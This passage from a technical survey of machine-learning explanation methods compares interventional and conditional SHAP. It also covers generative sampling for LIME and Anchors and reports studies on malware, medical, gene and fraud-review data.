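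To test this, Mohseni and colleagues added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018. When they copied each of 20 features once, the originals' total attribution in LightGBM fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5%, close to the predicted half. The copies received 2.26, and accuracy did not change. In a longer series of tests with up to 100 copies, the average loss was 44.6% for LightGBM and 37.9% for XGBoost, where some groups of features lost more than 80% and others briefly gained.

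Mohseni and colleagues take this as proof that the explanation changed while the detector stayed the same. But they also attribute the pattern to how the tree-building algorithms choose between identical features. If the trees used some of the copies, it was correct to credit those copies, and part of the shift reflects a real change in the model. An analyst could still be misled, because a strong signal spread over many similar features looks like many weak ones.

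They recommend SHAP as a limited diagnostic. Analysts should state which data distribution they used and check the explanation against what they know about malware, instead of treating the plot as a complete account of why a file is malicious.

### Drawing more realistic samples

An explainer can also use a generative model to produce realistic copies, much as the generative counterfactual methods do. *Which LIME should I trust?* lists a version of LIME that does this. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes another, which uses a generative adversarial network.

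*GANchors* tested the idea for Anchors in 2019, on handwritten digits divided into 15 segments. To make a copy, the method searches the network's latent space for an image that matches the segments in the rule, then uses that image to fill in the rest. The average rule shrank from 4.2 segments to 1.6. Precision rose from 0.982 to 0.993, but each method was scored on its own copies, so the two figures are not directly comparable. An explanation took 1.62 minutes instead of 0.08, and an early version of GANchors took 35 minutes.

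The shorter rules may be less informative about the classifier. If the segments in a rule contain a curve that occurs only in a 2, the generator can only complete it as a 2. The classifier then labels every copy as a 2, even if it relies on a different part of the digit. *GANchors* acknowledges that such a rule may include pixels that merely correlate with the ones that matter.

The conditional version of SHAP is difficult to compute because it needs a separate average for every group of known features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) estimates these averages with TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN takes a table's training rows as input and makes predictions without further training, so the method doesn't require training a new model for each group.

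They compared it with other methods on five data sets. Their error score is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and its estimated average prediction when only some features are known. On data about abalone, a shellfish, the score was 9.14 when the missing features were drawn independently of the known ones, 1.18 with a variational autoencoder and 1.14 with TabPFN. The autoencoder took nearly 12 hours and TabPFN took 4 minutes, although TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the autoencoder on an ordinary one.

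Computing time grows quickly with the number of features. The Adult census data have 14 features, which form 16,384 groups, and explaining 162 people took TabPFN about three days at its slower setting and 11 hours at its faster one. Independent sampling took 70 minutes. The error fell from 0.041 to 0.029, a smaller improvement than on the abalone data. Unrealistic combinations matter less in Adult because its numerical features are only weakly correlated, while those in the abalone data are strongly correlated.

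The score is designed to be lowest for the exact conditional averages, so it measures how well a method estimates them. It doesn't measure whether a user should want those averages, so a lower score doesn't mean that conditional SHAP is the better explanation. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) adds that conditional methods inherit the errors of whatever model estimates the distribution. If the generator is wrong about which features go together, the explanation will be wrong too, and the user may blame the classifier.

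### The case for unrealistic inputs

Detectors A and B are different programs, but you can see the difference only by testing them on the impossible connection. For someone who wants to know what each program computes, it is correct for the explanations of A and B to differ, and conditional SHAP hides that difference. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that both versions of SHAP are useful, but for different purposes.

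In one study, a linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index, to predict whether people would die within five years. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with the features the model used.

Chen and colleagues then compared the two versions on loan applications. For each applicant, they changed up to ten features to their average values, starting with the ones that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional rankings. This is less surprising than it sounds. In a linear model with coefficient $\beta_i$ for a feature with average $\mu_i$, the interventional value is

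$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i),$$

which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature moves to its average. The test therefore measures the very quantity that interventional SHAP calculates. It still supports the practical point that changing a feature the model ignores will not help an applicant.

Conditional SHAP did better when the aim was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso model, which tends to select one gene from a group of similar ones and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP identified more of the 40 because the method also assigned importance to genes the model had ignored. Switching to a model that spreads its weights over similar genes also helped, without any change to SHAP.

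Credit for an unused feature can also be useful in an audit. A lender may remove race from its model but keep features that correlate with it, and conditional SHAP can reveal the connection by giving credit to race. That credit doesn't show that the model uses race directly. An auditor could also look for the connection without SHAP, by checking which of the model's features correlate with race. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over whether such indirect influence belongs in an explanation.

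Software often makes this choice for the user. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, use interventional sampling by default. According to the paper, the unrealistic copies are a real drawback when the user wants to know which features carry information about the prediction in real data, rather than what happens when someone changes them.

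More realistic samples may not lead to better decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of SHAP that differ in how they fill in missing features, including interventional and conditional ones. The 37 participants, among them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, some with explanations and some without. None of the eight versions improved their performance, but the explanations consistently made them more confident.
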